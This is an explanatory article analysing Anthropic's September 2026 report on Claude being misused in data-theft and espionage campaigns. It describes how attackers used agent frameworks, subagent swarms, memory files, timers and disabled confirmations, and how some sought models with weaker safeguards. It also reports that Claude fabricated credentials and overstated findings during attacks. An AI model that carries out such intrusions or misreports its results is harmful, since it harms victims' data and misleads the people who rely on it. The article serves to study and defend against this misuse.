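# Cyberattacks and data theft run with Claude: how much was automated in the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

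## What Anthropic reported in September 2026

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models. Its Threat Intelligence team looks for people who use Claude to do harm, closes their accounts and from time to time publishes its findings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, follows three such reports from 2025 and covers activity the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is 154 pages long, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026).

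The cases fall into seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and "illicit distillation", which means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Among the non-cyber cases, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) highlights a system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards and a cell in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket. The non-cyber cases have little bearing on how far a hacking campaign can run without a person. The evidence on that is in the cyber part, on pages 4 to 40 of Anthropic's PDF edition.

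Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They show how far automation went among attackers the company caught and thought worth writing up, but not among criminals who use Claude in general.

### The five cases

Anthropic gives each attacker a label made of the letters GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and a number. The word "group" is loose. One label belongs to a single person, another to several clusters of criminals who seem to have worked with their own tools. Five of the labels belong to campaigns of intrusion and data theft:

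- GTG-50014 covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it unless they pay.
- GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking actor, in it for money, who moved from hotel-booking and financial platforms to AI companies and stole their API keys (secret strings that let a program use a paid service on its owner's account).
- GTG-50029 was one French-speaking hacktivist, a person who hacks for a political cause, who attacked European parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026 using Claude through stolen keys.
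- GTG-20006 spied on governments, armed forces and drone makers, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.
- GTG-10007 is a Chinese-speaking team, probably in the city of Changsha and including two undergraduates, that hunted for unknown flaws in security products, targeted roughly fifty organisations and collected foreign military documents in bulk.

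A sixth label in the cyber part, GTG-50021, refers to a fraud. Its operators sold cheap "Claude" access that connected buyers to a different model, and stole the buyers' logins.

### From chatbot to agent

An attacker who uses Claude as a chatbot might paste in an unfamiliar error message, read the explanation, type a command on their own machine and come back with the result. Claude may supply most of the knowledge, but the person still carries out every action, so the attack moves only as fast as they can type.

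An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using tools and running commands over many steps. The software around the model is most of what makes it an agent. This software runs each command the model produces on a real computer and feeds the output back to the model, which then produces the next command. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is finished, the model gets stuck, or someone stops it. A person may have typed only one sentence to start it.

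Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% of them had used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. They also found that the choice between chat window, programming interface and agent did not indicate how dangerous an actor was. A person using an agent can approve each command, or can ask it for a piece of malware and run it by hand later. The use of an agent in a campaign therefore shows very little about how much of the campaign ran without a person.

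More depends on the agent framework, the software that gives a model tools and memory and divides work among several agents, which Guru and colleagues call scaffolding. An early example is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers ran Claude Code on a machine set up for security testing and, as Guru and colleagues describe, connected it to open-source programs that professional testers use to probe networks. This let Claude carry out actions as well as recommend them. The techniques were not remarkable. GTG-1002 used 30 from the standard catalogue, fewer than several low-risk actors in the 832, but it received the maximum risk score of 100 because of the way its framework chained them together.

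Frameworks also use subagents, which are agents given part of a job by a lead agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, each subagent has its own instructions, permitted tools and context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It works independently and returns a summary. This keeps long search results out of a programmer's main conversation. It also lets an attacker's lead agent split fifty servers among many subagents, have them all work at once, and read only the findings. GTG-10007 routinely ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms" in this way, both to scout networks and to work inside them.

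The other addition is memory. A model starts each session with no record of the last one, so a person has to supply the context again each time, unless a framework saves notes to files and loads them at the start. GTG-10007's saved files included target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each intrusion and standing instructions, so a new session could resume in the middle of a campaign. If a timer also starts the sessions, no person needs to be present.

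PentAGI, a framework for automated security testing, is free to download, so attackers do not have to build their own. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used publicly available frameworks of this type. It also concludes that the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

### Seven steps of a data-theft campaign

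Security specialists call the stages of an attack, taken in order, a kill chain, and they divide it in various ways. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has 14 categories. Anthropic's own diagram of the ShinyHunters cases has eight stages, several of them peculiar to criminals who trade in stolen passwords. For working out who did what, a division into seven steps is fine enough:

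1. *Choosing targets.* A spy usually starts from a list of organisations. A criminal who collects stolen credentials in bulk may start from whichever one happens to work and learn afterwards whose it is, so that nobody has chosen the victim in the ordinary sense.
2. *Reconnaissance.* The attacker finds out what systems a target has and where they are weak.
3. *Getting in.* This is exploitation: using a weakness or a stolen credential to enter a system. The weakness may be a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists. The credential may be a password, an API key or an access token, a digital pass that keeps a user or program signed in without a password.
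4. *Extending access.* The first machine an attacker reaches seldom holds anything valuable. From there the attacker looks for more credentials, moves to other machines and tries to gain an administrator's powers. If the victim is a SaaS provider, a company that runs software online for other organisations and holds their data, one break-in can open the separate areas, or tenants, of many customers.
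5. *Taking data.* Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's systems. Somebody or something also has to find the valuable material and sort it, which used to be slow work when a haul ran to hundreds of gigabytes.
6. *Keeping access.* Victims change passwords and security products learn to recognise malware. The attacker creates new credentials, registers new devices or rebuilds the malware so that it goes unnoticed again.
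7. *Using or selling the data.* A criminal extorts the victim or finds a buyer, a spy service reads the mail, a hacktivist publishes.

Real campaigns do not follow these steps in order. Data taken from one victim in step 5 often contains the credentials for step 3 against the next, and an attacker may repeat the middle steps dozens of times before anyone tries to make money. Software can also handle steps 2 and 5 entirely while a person does all of step 7.

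Attackers have not used Claude equally at all of these steps. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the 832 banned accounts had used AI to prepare for attacks by developing capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, a central part of step 4. Those 54 also had the highest average risk score of any group in the data. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail on record to classify, so it is not random. Even so, it suggests that the five cases, most of which involved AI working inside victims' systems, come from a small, unusually capable minority of the users Anthropic sees misusing Claude.

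### Which models the attackers used

The attackers used three Claude models: Haiku, which is the smallest and cheapest, Sonnet, which is mid-sized, and Opus, which is the largest of the three. In the cyber cases, Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger models, Fable and Mythos. Across all seven areas of harm, it found only one case of malicious activity on those models, which involved distillation.

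When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it said they were the same underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 went to everyone, but with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks in Anthropic's own tests, so an attacker had little to gain by choosing it over Opus 4.8.

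Fable 5 was also available to the public for only about nine weeks of the nine-month window. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models on 12 June, after the US government placed export controls on them, and brought them back on 1 July.

One detail from the distillation part does suggest that the safeguards had some effect. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up. Anthropic says its employees then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They were right about Opus 4.6, which had no safeguards that block cyber requests, as Anthropic noted at Fable's launch. The five cases, then, involved models a tier below Anthropic's best, so they are poor evidence of what an attacker could do with the best models if the safeguards were removed.

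### Uplift and the headline claim

Anthropic measures the effect of AI on an attacker by "uplift", which it defines as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and considers in terms of speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, one ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. As an example of scale, GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic doesn't define depth separately, but it describes attackers drawing on deeper knowledge and reaching further into their targets' systems. A fair example is GTG-20006, which stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and in several days of analysis recovered its design, its parts list and details of an unannounced product.

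Measuring uplift requires a comparison with the same attack carried out without AI, and nobody has one. Anthropic's estimate that these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier may well be right, but it is a judgement made without that comparison. Uplift is also different from automation. Several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations in which, by Anthropic's account, a person directed every step.

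Anthropic's main claim about automation is that a majority of the operations were "enabled by AI via direct execution or orchestration". Execution means that the model ran the commands itself, and orchestration means that it divided up a job and handed the parts to other agents. According to the same passage, people stayed involved "by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration". Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) more bluntly described the humans as often overseers and not hands-on operators. Of the seven steps, people would therefore do the first and check the fifth. Later in the report, Anthropic adds that they also did the seventh, making money from what the AI found. The AI would then have done most of the work in between.

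Anthropic's wording is less precise than that division suggests. The company gives no count behind "majority", and the majority is of cases it selected. An operation can qualify because AI executed commands in it, even if a person ordered each one, and Anthropic's own examples range from conversational help to agents that worked for hours or days with minimal supervision. "Reviewing exfiltration" is also ambiguous. It could mean approving a transfer before any data leaves, in which case the theft depends on that person, or only reading the data after it has been stolen.

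## How to judge how much of an attack ran without a person

Whether a person looks at stolen data before or after the theft is one instance of a wider difficulty. At every step of a campaign, somebody or something decides that the step should happen, carries it out, and checks whether it worked. An attacker can hand one of those jobs to an AI model and keep the other two, and it would still be true, though not very informative, that AI "did" the step. For each of the seven steps it therefore helps to ask who decided, who carried it out and who checked the result, and then to give the step one of four grades:

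- *Human-directed*: a person orders each action or each target, and the AI carries it out.
- *Supervised*: the AI carries out a series of actions, and a person approves or corrects at certain points.
- *Unattended*: the AI runs the step from start to finish with no person taking part.
- *Not stated*: the published account does not settle the matter.

The result is often "not stated", because investigators mostly describe what the AI did, and not mentioning a person doesn't prove that nobody was involved. A step counts as "unattended" only if the investigators say outright that nobody took part, or describe an arrangement, such as a timer, that rules out anyone taking part.

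A step is unattended if it would run to the end while the attacker slept, even if the attacker checked the results in the morning. It is supervised if it would stop and wait for the attacker's approval.

Researchers have built many scales for rating autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to security tools, up to a level 5 that it treats as an aspiration, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys similar scales for agents in general. These scales suit products better than attack campaigns. According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure what a system can do in a test. Judging a real attack requires knowing what the attacker let the system do, which can change from one step to the next.

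*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, offers a closer model, which sets a level for each class of action. It also separates three human roles that people often treat as one. Two of them matter for judging an attack. An operator approves individual actions, while a supervisor decides which actions need approval. The same attacker can be both. But a count of human decisions would record turning off approvals as one decision, even though it may cover thousands of later actions.

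### Four measures and an invented example

Claims about whole campaigns usually rest on one of four measures:

- *Share of actions*: the actions the AI took, divided by all the actions in the campaign.
- *Number of human decisions*: how often a person had to choose or approve something before the work could go on.
- *Hours run unattended*: how long the agents worked with nobody taking part, in total or in the longest single stretch.
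- *Victims handled at once*: how many intrusions were under way side by side.

These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. One attacker targets one company in a campaign that lasts 40 hours and takes 1,000 actions. Agents take 900 of those actions and the attacker takes 100. The attacker spends two hours on the campaign in total and makes all five go-ahead decisions: which company to attack, whether to break in, whether to use an administrator's stolen password, which databases to copy, and how much money to demand.

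"90% autonomous", "95% of the time unattended" and "every key decision human" are all true of this attack because they measure different things. The first is the share of actions the agents took (900 of 1,000), the second is the share of time the attacker was absent (38 of 40 hours), and the third is the share of key decisions a person made.

The share of actions is the easiest measure to inflate. If one of the agents' 900 actions was a scan that sent 9,000 probes, and an analyst counts each probe separately, the agents' share rises from 90% to 99%, although the attack is the same. Failed attempts also inflate the share, since an agent that tries a password that doesn't work 200 times has taken 200 actions.

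The 38-hour total can also mislead, because it doesn't show how long the agents worked between decisions. If the first decision started the campaign and the other four came at even intervals, the agents never worked for more than about eight hours before they needed an answer. The number of decisions can mislead too, because it counts the choice of victim the same as a reflexive "yes".

In the example, the attacker handles one victim at a time. But if each campaign needs only two hours of attention, the attacker could in principle run twenty in the same 40 hours by working without sleep. The number of victims handled at once is useful for measuring scale, but it is a poor measure of independence because an ordinary scanning program with no AI can also probe thousands of companies at once. None of the four measures includes the weeks someone may have spent building the agent framework beforehand.

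In the invented campaign, choosing the target and setting the ransom are human-directed, reconnaissance is unattended, and the steps from the break-in to the theft are supervised. Unlike "90% autonomous", this breakdown shows where the campaign would have stopped without its attacker.

### GTG-2002 and "vibe hacking"

Anthropic had published two detailed accounts of AI-run intrusions before September 2026, and they show how these measures get mixed up. The first, in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), describes a single criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. At least 17 organisations may have been victims within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

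Claude took part in nearly every step. It scanned thousands of gateways that employees use to connect to their companies' networks, collected credentials, altered malware to evade antivirus software, and sorted the stolen records. It also analysed victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal had put preferred methods and target priorities in a file of standing instructions, but Anthropic described the file as only a guide and wrote that Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into a network and which data to take. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic printed as an illustration, the criminal had switched off confirmations.

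Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes the result they want and a model writes the code. The term has had several meanings. In August 2025 it meant using coding agents to carry out operations on victims' networks. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used it for attackers with limited technical skill doing what once required experts. By September 2026, Anthropic was applying it to operators who set a general goal and let the AI work out the victim's systems, write the scripts and keep trying until the job was done. Only the last meaning has much to do with how often a person steps in.

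"End-to-end" is no steadier. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that in the GTG-2002 case Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark that OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes. Six months later the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. (That has since changed: *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes a July 2026 breach at the AI company Hugging Face as driven end to end by agents.)

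Anthropic later played down the autonomy of GTG-2002. When it reported a more automated case in November 2025, it wrote that in the earlier operation "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". This is compatible with Klein's remark if he was describing who carried out the steps and Anthropic was describing who decided on them. Both statements are harder to reconcile with the claim that Claude made strategic decisions.

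"Supervised" is the safest grade for the break-ins and for the movement inside networks, where the August report describes Claude giving support and guidance in real time. Claude also proposed the amount and wording of the ransom demands, but the report does not state who approved them or dealt with the victims. The report gives a figure for only one of the four measures, victims, and that figure is a total for the month. The simulated summary includes an instruction to move on to the next victim when one was finished, so the criminal may have attacked them largely in turn.

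### GTG-1002 and the 80–90%

The second precedent, the Chinese state-sponsored campaign GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat reported four. Anthropic's full report describes each phase of the campaign in enough detail to grade most of the seven steps.

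| Step | Who decided | Who carried it out | Who checked | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | People entered each target | Not stated | Human-directed |
| Reconnaissance | Claude, once it had a target | Claude | A person, afterwards | Unattended |
| Getting in | A person approved the move to exploitation | Claude | Claude tested the exploit, and a person reviewed the findings | Supervised |
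| Extending access | A person authorised the use of stolen credentials | Claude | A person reviewed the credentials | Supervised |
| Taking data | A person approved the final selection | Claude | A person read Claude's summary | Supervised |
| Keeping access | Claude, in the one example given | Claude created a hidden account | A person, afterwards | Unattended in that example |
| Using the data | Not stated | Other teams seem to have taken over the access | Not stated | Not stated |

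The grade for taking data is less certain than it looks. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logs in, extracts the password records, creates the hidden account, downloads the results "to local system", sorts them and writes a summary. A person approves the "final exfiltration targets" only after these steps. Anthropic doesn't explain which machine "local system" refers to, but if it was the attackers' own, the data had already left the victim before anybody approved its removal.

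The case became famous for Anthropic's statement that Claude independently executed about 80 to 90% "of all tactical work", while people served in "strategic supervisory roles". Tactical work here means hands-on tasks such as scanning, breaking in, testing credentials and searching databases, but not choosing targets. Yet Anthropic then put human engagement at 10 to 20% "of total effort". The two shares add up to 100% only if tactical work is the whole effort, which would leave out the strategic work that people did.

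Later accounts changed what the 80–90% was a share of. Anthropic's web summary said AI performed 80–90% "of the campaign". The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), in a letter asking the company to testify, stayed close to the original wording with "tactical workload". Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, spoke to two of the committee's subcommittees of 80–90% of the human tasks that an effective attack requires, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave the figure as 80–90% of the "effort". Shares of tasks, of effort and of a campaign are different quantities and need not be equal.

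Anthropic also did not publish a count behind the figure. It inferred the share from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. The web summary first gave the volume as "thousands of requests per second", but a correction the next day changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The percentage is best read as an investigator's estimate of who did the hands-on work.

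The figure is almost certainly not a share of time, because the full report's two worked examples would give a higher number. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, a database theft takes Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. Whether we compare the low ends of these ranges or the high ends, the person accounts for about 3 to 5% of the total time and Claude the rest.

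Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". According to the full report, operators began a campaign by entering a target, which suggests that each organisation was a separate campaign. Thirty targets could then have required 120 to 180 decisions if every attack had run its full course, but most failed, so the real total was probably well below that. *BlueSTAR* drops "per hacking campaign" and puts "only four to six decision points" directly after the thirty targets, so a reader would think that people made only about five decisions in the whole operation.

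The decisions Anthropic lists are which target to choose, whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and which data to take and keep. Any of them could stop an attack. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on what the operators typed. Two of its examples are slight interventions, "yes, continue" and "don't continue". In a third, the operator told Claude that something didn't look right and asked whether it was sure. A person who types that has read the output and doubts it, which is much more involvement than just approving or stopping the next step.

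The attackers had reason to doubt Claude's results. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available material as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to validate every result carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also make the percentage harder to interpret, because actions based on a false credential would increase Claude's share of the work without advancing the attack. Careful validation is also hard to fit into two to ten minutes, so either the checks were quicker than they sound, or software did some of them, or the attackers spent time that the examples leave out.

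### What the sceptics disputed

Many security researchers did not believe the account, or thought it mattered less than Anthropic claimed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, others told the press they had found that agents could not complete tasks with many steps without human input, and that AI did not automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools. They also pointed to the low success rate.

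Anthropic had already acknowledged that the tools were ordinary and that only the way the framework chained them together was new. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, calling the attacks themselves trivial and the largely self-driven orchestration frightening. The success rate has little bearing on how much of an attack was automated, since an operation can run without people and still fail against most of its targets.

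Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, objected to the percentage. She told Live Science that the campaign looked like "a hybrid model", with AI running the phases and people supervising the critical decisions, and that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Anthropic had reported nearly the same division of work between AI and people, and the disagreement is over whether to call it autonomy. IAPS, a think tank that took Anthropic's account largely at face value, described the campaign in much the same way. Its *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* calls the agent "semi-autonomous" and says that people had moved from operating to supervising, and that Claude Code could not have carried out the campaign without custom software around it.

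The speed of the requests shows only that nobody was typing them. Anthropic argued that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model", because no human could send several requests a second for a sustained period, but a plain script can do that too. Anthropic also mentioned in passing that Claude took in far more data than it put out as text. This is better evidence, because it suggests that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person, and a scanning script cannot read a company's database and sort the contents by intelligence value. It supports the claim that Claude carried out the analysis, but doesn't show who decided what was worth having.

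Klein's other answers to VentureBeat were about efficiency. He said Claude had done "the work of nearly an entire red team" (a group of professionals who attack a client's systems to test them) and that months of work had shrunk to days. VentureBeat wrote that three to six months of work had shrunk to 24 to 48 hours, and cited Anthropic's report as saying that such campaigns traditionally needed 10 to 15 skilled operators. Neither figure is in the report.

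Another complaint was that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn, an offensive security specialist. djnn noted that threat reports normally list domain names, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders look for the same attacker, and that Anthropic had published none. The Stack contrasted Anthropic with the security firm Volexity, which had published such traces a month earlier, along with its reasons for thinking another China-linked group used language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

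Anthropic had told the authorities and industry partners about the campaign and shared information with affected organisations, but this didn't help outside readers. The September 2026 report, by contrast, publishes technical traces for most of the intrusion cases. These help defenders establish that an attack took place. They would not have settled the argument over the 80–90% figure, because an address or a file fingerprint is the same whether or not a person approved the action.

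The objections don't disprove the general account of GTG-1002 as a supervised operation in which Claude did most of the hands-on work and people could stop it at each major escalation. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was probably overstated, but he told Live Science that many of its details seemed credible. There is little evidence for the exact percentage.

### Three levels and two caveats

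In September 2026 Anthropic dropped the percentage. The cyber part of its report gives no overall share for any campaign. The nearest thing is a remark that agents did "nearly all of the work" in one ShinyHunters affiliate's thefts, which Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, passed on to readers of Fortune. Anthropic instead describes a range of autonomy with three levels:

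1. Attackers used Claude in conversation, as an engineering assistant that helped to create malware, phishing kits and surveillance tools.
2. Attackers had Claude run commands against victims' networks, collect credentials and copy data, while a person made each individual targeting decision.
3. Groups of agents scouted, broke into and stole from several victims side by side, working for hours or even days with minimal human input or supervision.

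Anthropic names GTG-20006 as an example of the second level and GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 as examples of the third. It adds that two attackers ran some jobs on a timer with no person involved: GTG-10007 collected documents, and GTG-20006 renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage. GTG-20006 is therefore an example of the second level that also ran some steps without a person, which is a good reason to grade each step of an attack rather than the attacker.

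The levels also do not match the four grades. The first two levels are both human-directed, because at the first a person does the work with Claude's help and at the second a person picks every target. The third ranges from supervised to unattended, because "minimal" input could mean none at all or a few approvals that the whole attack depended on. GTG-1002 would not fit neatly into one level, because people chose the targets, as at the second, and agents worked through several intrusions in parallel, as at the third.

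The September report says that "GTG-10002, as previously reported", built its own attack framework. This appears to be GTG-1002 from the earlier report. The other attackers in the cyber part have five-digit numbers, so Anthropic may have renumbered the group, or the extra zero may be a typing error.

The first of Anthropic's two caveats about its levels is that people "retained the decisions that matter most to them", which were choosing targets, making money from the findings, and reviewing results. The phrase "to them" is important because an attacker may not care about choices that matter a great deal to a victim, such as which employee's files an agent opens on the way to a database. GTG-2002 was an earlier exception to this pattern, having left the size of the ransom largely to Claude in 2025.

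The second caveat is that autonomy doesn't determine how much harm an attack does. Autonomy makes an operation larger, faster and cheaper, but severity depends on much else, and a person directed every step of several of the worst break-ins. An attacker who approves every command could steal all of a hospital's records, which would do more harm than an unattended agent that spends a night collecting documents anyone could download.

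Autonomy changes which victims are worth attacking. Anthropic reasons that it cuts the attacker's costs while leaving the potential payoff about the same. If a small firm's data would bring a thief $5,000, that would not cover two weeks of a skilled hacker's time, but it would easily cover two hours of someone approving an AI's actions. Shao also concluded that many more companies may become worth attacking.

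## Data theft and extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data for money, is the kind of group that gains most when AI makes break-ins easier, because it already looks for the easiest way into a company. According to *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, a report by the security firm Sekoia written with Beazley Security, the group's targets each year have depended on which method of entry took the least effort to use on a large scale. The group began with badly protected cloud storage and access tokens from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It later moved to Snowflake accounts that had no second login check, programs connected to the customer-records service Salesforce, and a zero-day vulnerability in Oracle's PeopleSoft personnel software.

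ShinyHunters steals data and threatens to leak it unless the victim pays. MITRE's *ShinyHunters* (2026), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, dates the group to at least 2019 and lists calls, texts and emails to victims' employees demanding Bitcoin within 72 hours. In August 2026 the group demanded $13 million after claiming to have stolen data from the data-centre company CyrusOne, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*. The FBI links the group to more than 140 breaches, according to *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026). It puts the group's takings for 2026 at more than $70 million, according to *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026).

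Sekoia describes ShinyHunters as a brand that several separate crews share, and thinks this is why it has outlived so many arrests. It also outlived the arrest of a suspect by Dutch police on 15 September 2026, five days after Anthropic published its report. According to *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests* (Krebs, 2026), a second suspect then took over the name and boasted of stealing FBI personnel data before the authorities in Jordan detained him too.

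GTG-50014 is also a loose label. Anthropic suspects that the clusters it covers are ShinyHunters affiliates because their methods and aims match those of ShinyHunters. The Hacker News applied the label to only one of them, a French-speaking operator who goes by "frkoo", and listed the other affiliate separately. A statement that GTG-50014 ran autonomously may therefore not be true of every affiliate.

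Anthropic also names none of the victims. The FBI's totals cover ShinyHunters as a whole, and nobody has published evidence of how much of the $70 million came from break-ins that involved Claude.

### The search of 1.8 million apps

A phone app has to identify itself to the company's servers before it can fetch data from them. A careless developer may leave the key for this in the app's code, where anyone who downloads the app can find it. frkoo looked for such mistakes with ten servers rented from Amazon, which downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps from several app stores, took them apart and searched the code for keys, passwords and tokens. The system sent confirmed finds directly to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types of source.

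A second program collected access tokens from GitHub. Together, the two programs supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with frkoo.

None of this needs an AI model. The system repeated the same steps 1.8 million times, downloading a file, unpacking it and searching for text formatted like a key. For the search, frkoo used TruffleHog, a free program that companies use to find their own leaked secrets. ShinyHunters was using GitHub tokens years before AI agents were available. Claude may have written some of the code that tied the system together, but Anthropic doesn't specify what it contributed. Counting each download as an AI action would inflate the AI's share, as would counting every probe of a port scan.

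The affiliates then tested the keys and logins they had found before using or selling them. Anthropic mentions bulk checks of cloud keys, purpose-built tools for testing logins, and grading by resale value. A script can do most of the checking, since a key either works or doesn't. Grading could rely on a fixed price list, or a model could look at what an account opens and estimate what a buyer would pay.

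Some of the tests tried stolen credentials on live services. When such a test succeeds, it is itself an unauthorised entry, so software may have got into some victims' systems before any person or model had selected them. This makes it hard to say who chose the target. Sekoia reaches a similar conclusion about the collective's history, finding that its apparent shift from Asia towards the United States and western Europe resulted from the platforms and flaws it was exploiting at the time, not from a strategy.

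People still had some say in choosing targets. In its remarks on all the cyber cases, Anthropic describes attackers as "heavily involved in target selection", but it also contrasts GTG-50014 with operations in which a person made every targeting decision. Together, these statements suggest that software produced a long list of working credentials and people picked from it at least some of the time. The grade "supervised" fits best, although people were largely supervising an ordinary program.

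### What the affiliates took

Anthropic describes seven break-ins in enough detail to compare. It doesn't identify the victims, so some rows may describe the same victim. For example, the enterprise software company could be one of the two SaaS providers.

| Victim | What happened | AI's part, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology provider | Attackers copied more than a terabyte, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records | Not specified |
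| Airline | Attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records | Not specified |
| Energy company | Attackers claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes | Not specified |
| First SaaS provider | Attackers took data of about 200 customers, and more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 tenants in about 34 hours | Agents did "nearly all of the work" |
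| Second SaaS provider | Attackers took data of thousands of customers | Claude helped with interfaces and tokens, and built export tools |
| Enterprise software company | Attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours | Not specified |
| Owner of a cloud system | Attackers turned one stolen developer token into full control in about three hours | Not specified |

Anthropic describes what Claude did only for the two SaaS thefts. It gives no such description for the terabyte theft, which it considers one of the more serious compromises. Agents could have carried out that theft, or a person could have directed every step. Anthropic says elsewhere that a person directed every step in some serious break-ins, but it doesn't identify them.

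Anthropic states as fact that the attackers copied the technology provider's data. It reports only that they "accessed" the airline's systems, which does not establish that they took tens of millions of records. The attackers themselves claimed that they could control car chargers.

ShinyHunters' claims should be kept apart from the rest because an extortionist earns more by seeming dangerous. Sekoia found that the group has repeatedly published figures higher than what victims later confirmed. *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, after the theft from the FBI, the group called the whole thing a marketing campaign and said it had never meant to publish the files. Attackers may exaggerate to accomplices or to Claude for other reasons, so their boasts in a chat aren't proof either.

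In the case most striking for its speed, the attacker went from a developer token to full administrative control in about three hours. A developer token usually opens only part of a company's systems, while full administrative control lets someone read, change or delete nearly everything in them. Anthropic's banned users seldom asked AI to help with this step.

It is hard to tell how much of the speed was due to Claude. That depends partly on how much access the token gave, since a careless company may give a junior developer's account far more than it needs. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the actions Claude took unprompted, or whether the attacker worked at the keyboard for all three hours, as a person easily could. In its closing remarks on the cyber cases, Anthropic refers to "breaches completed in two to three hours", but in this case the attackers had only gained control of the system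 by then and copied its databases afterwards.

### "Nearly all of the work"

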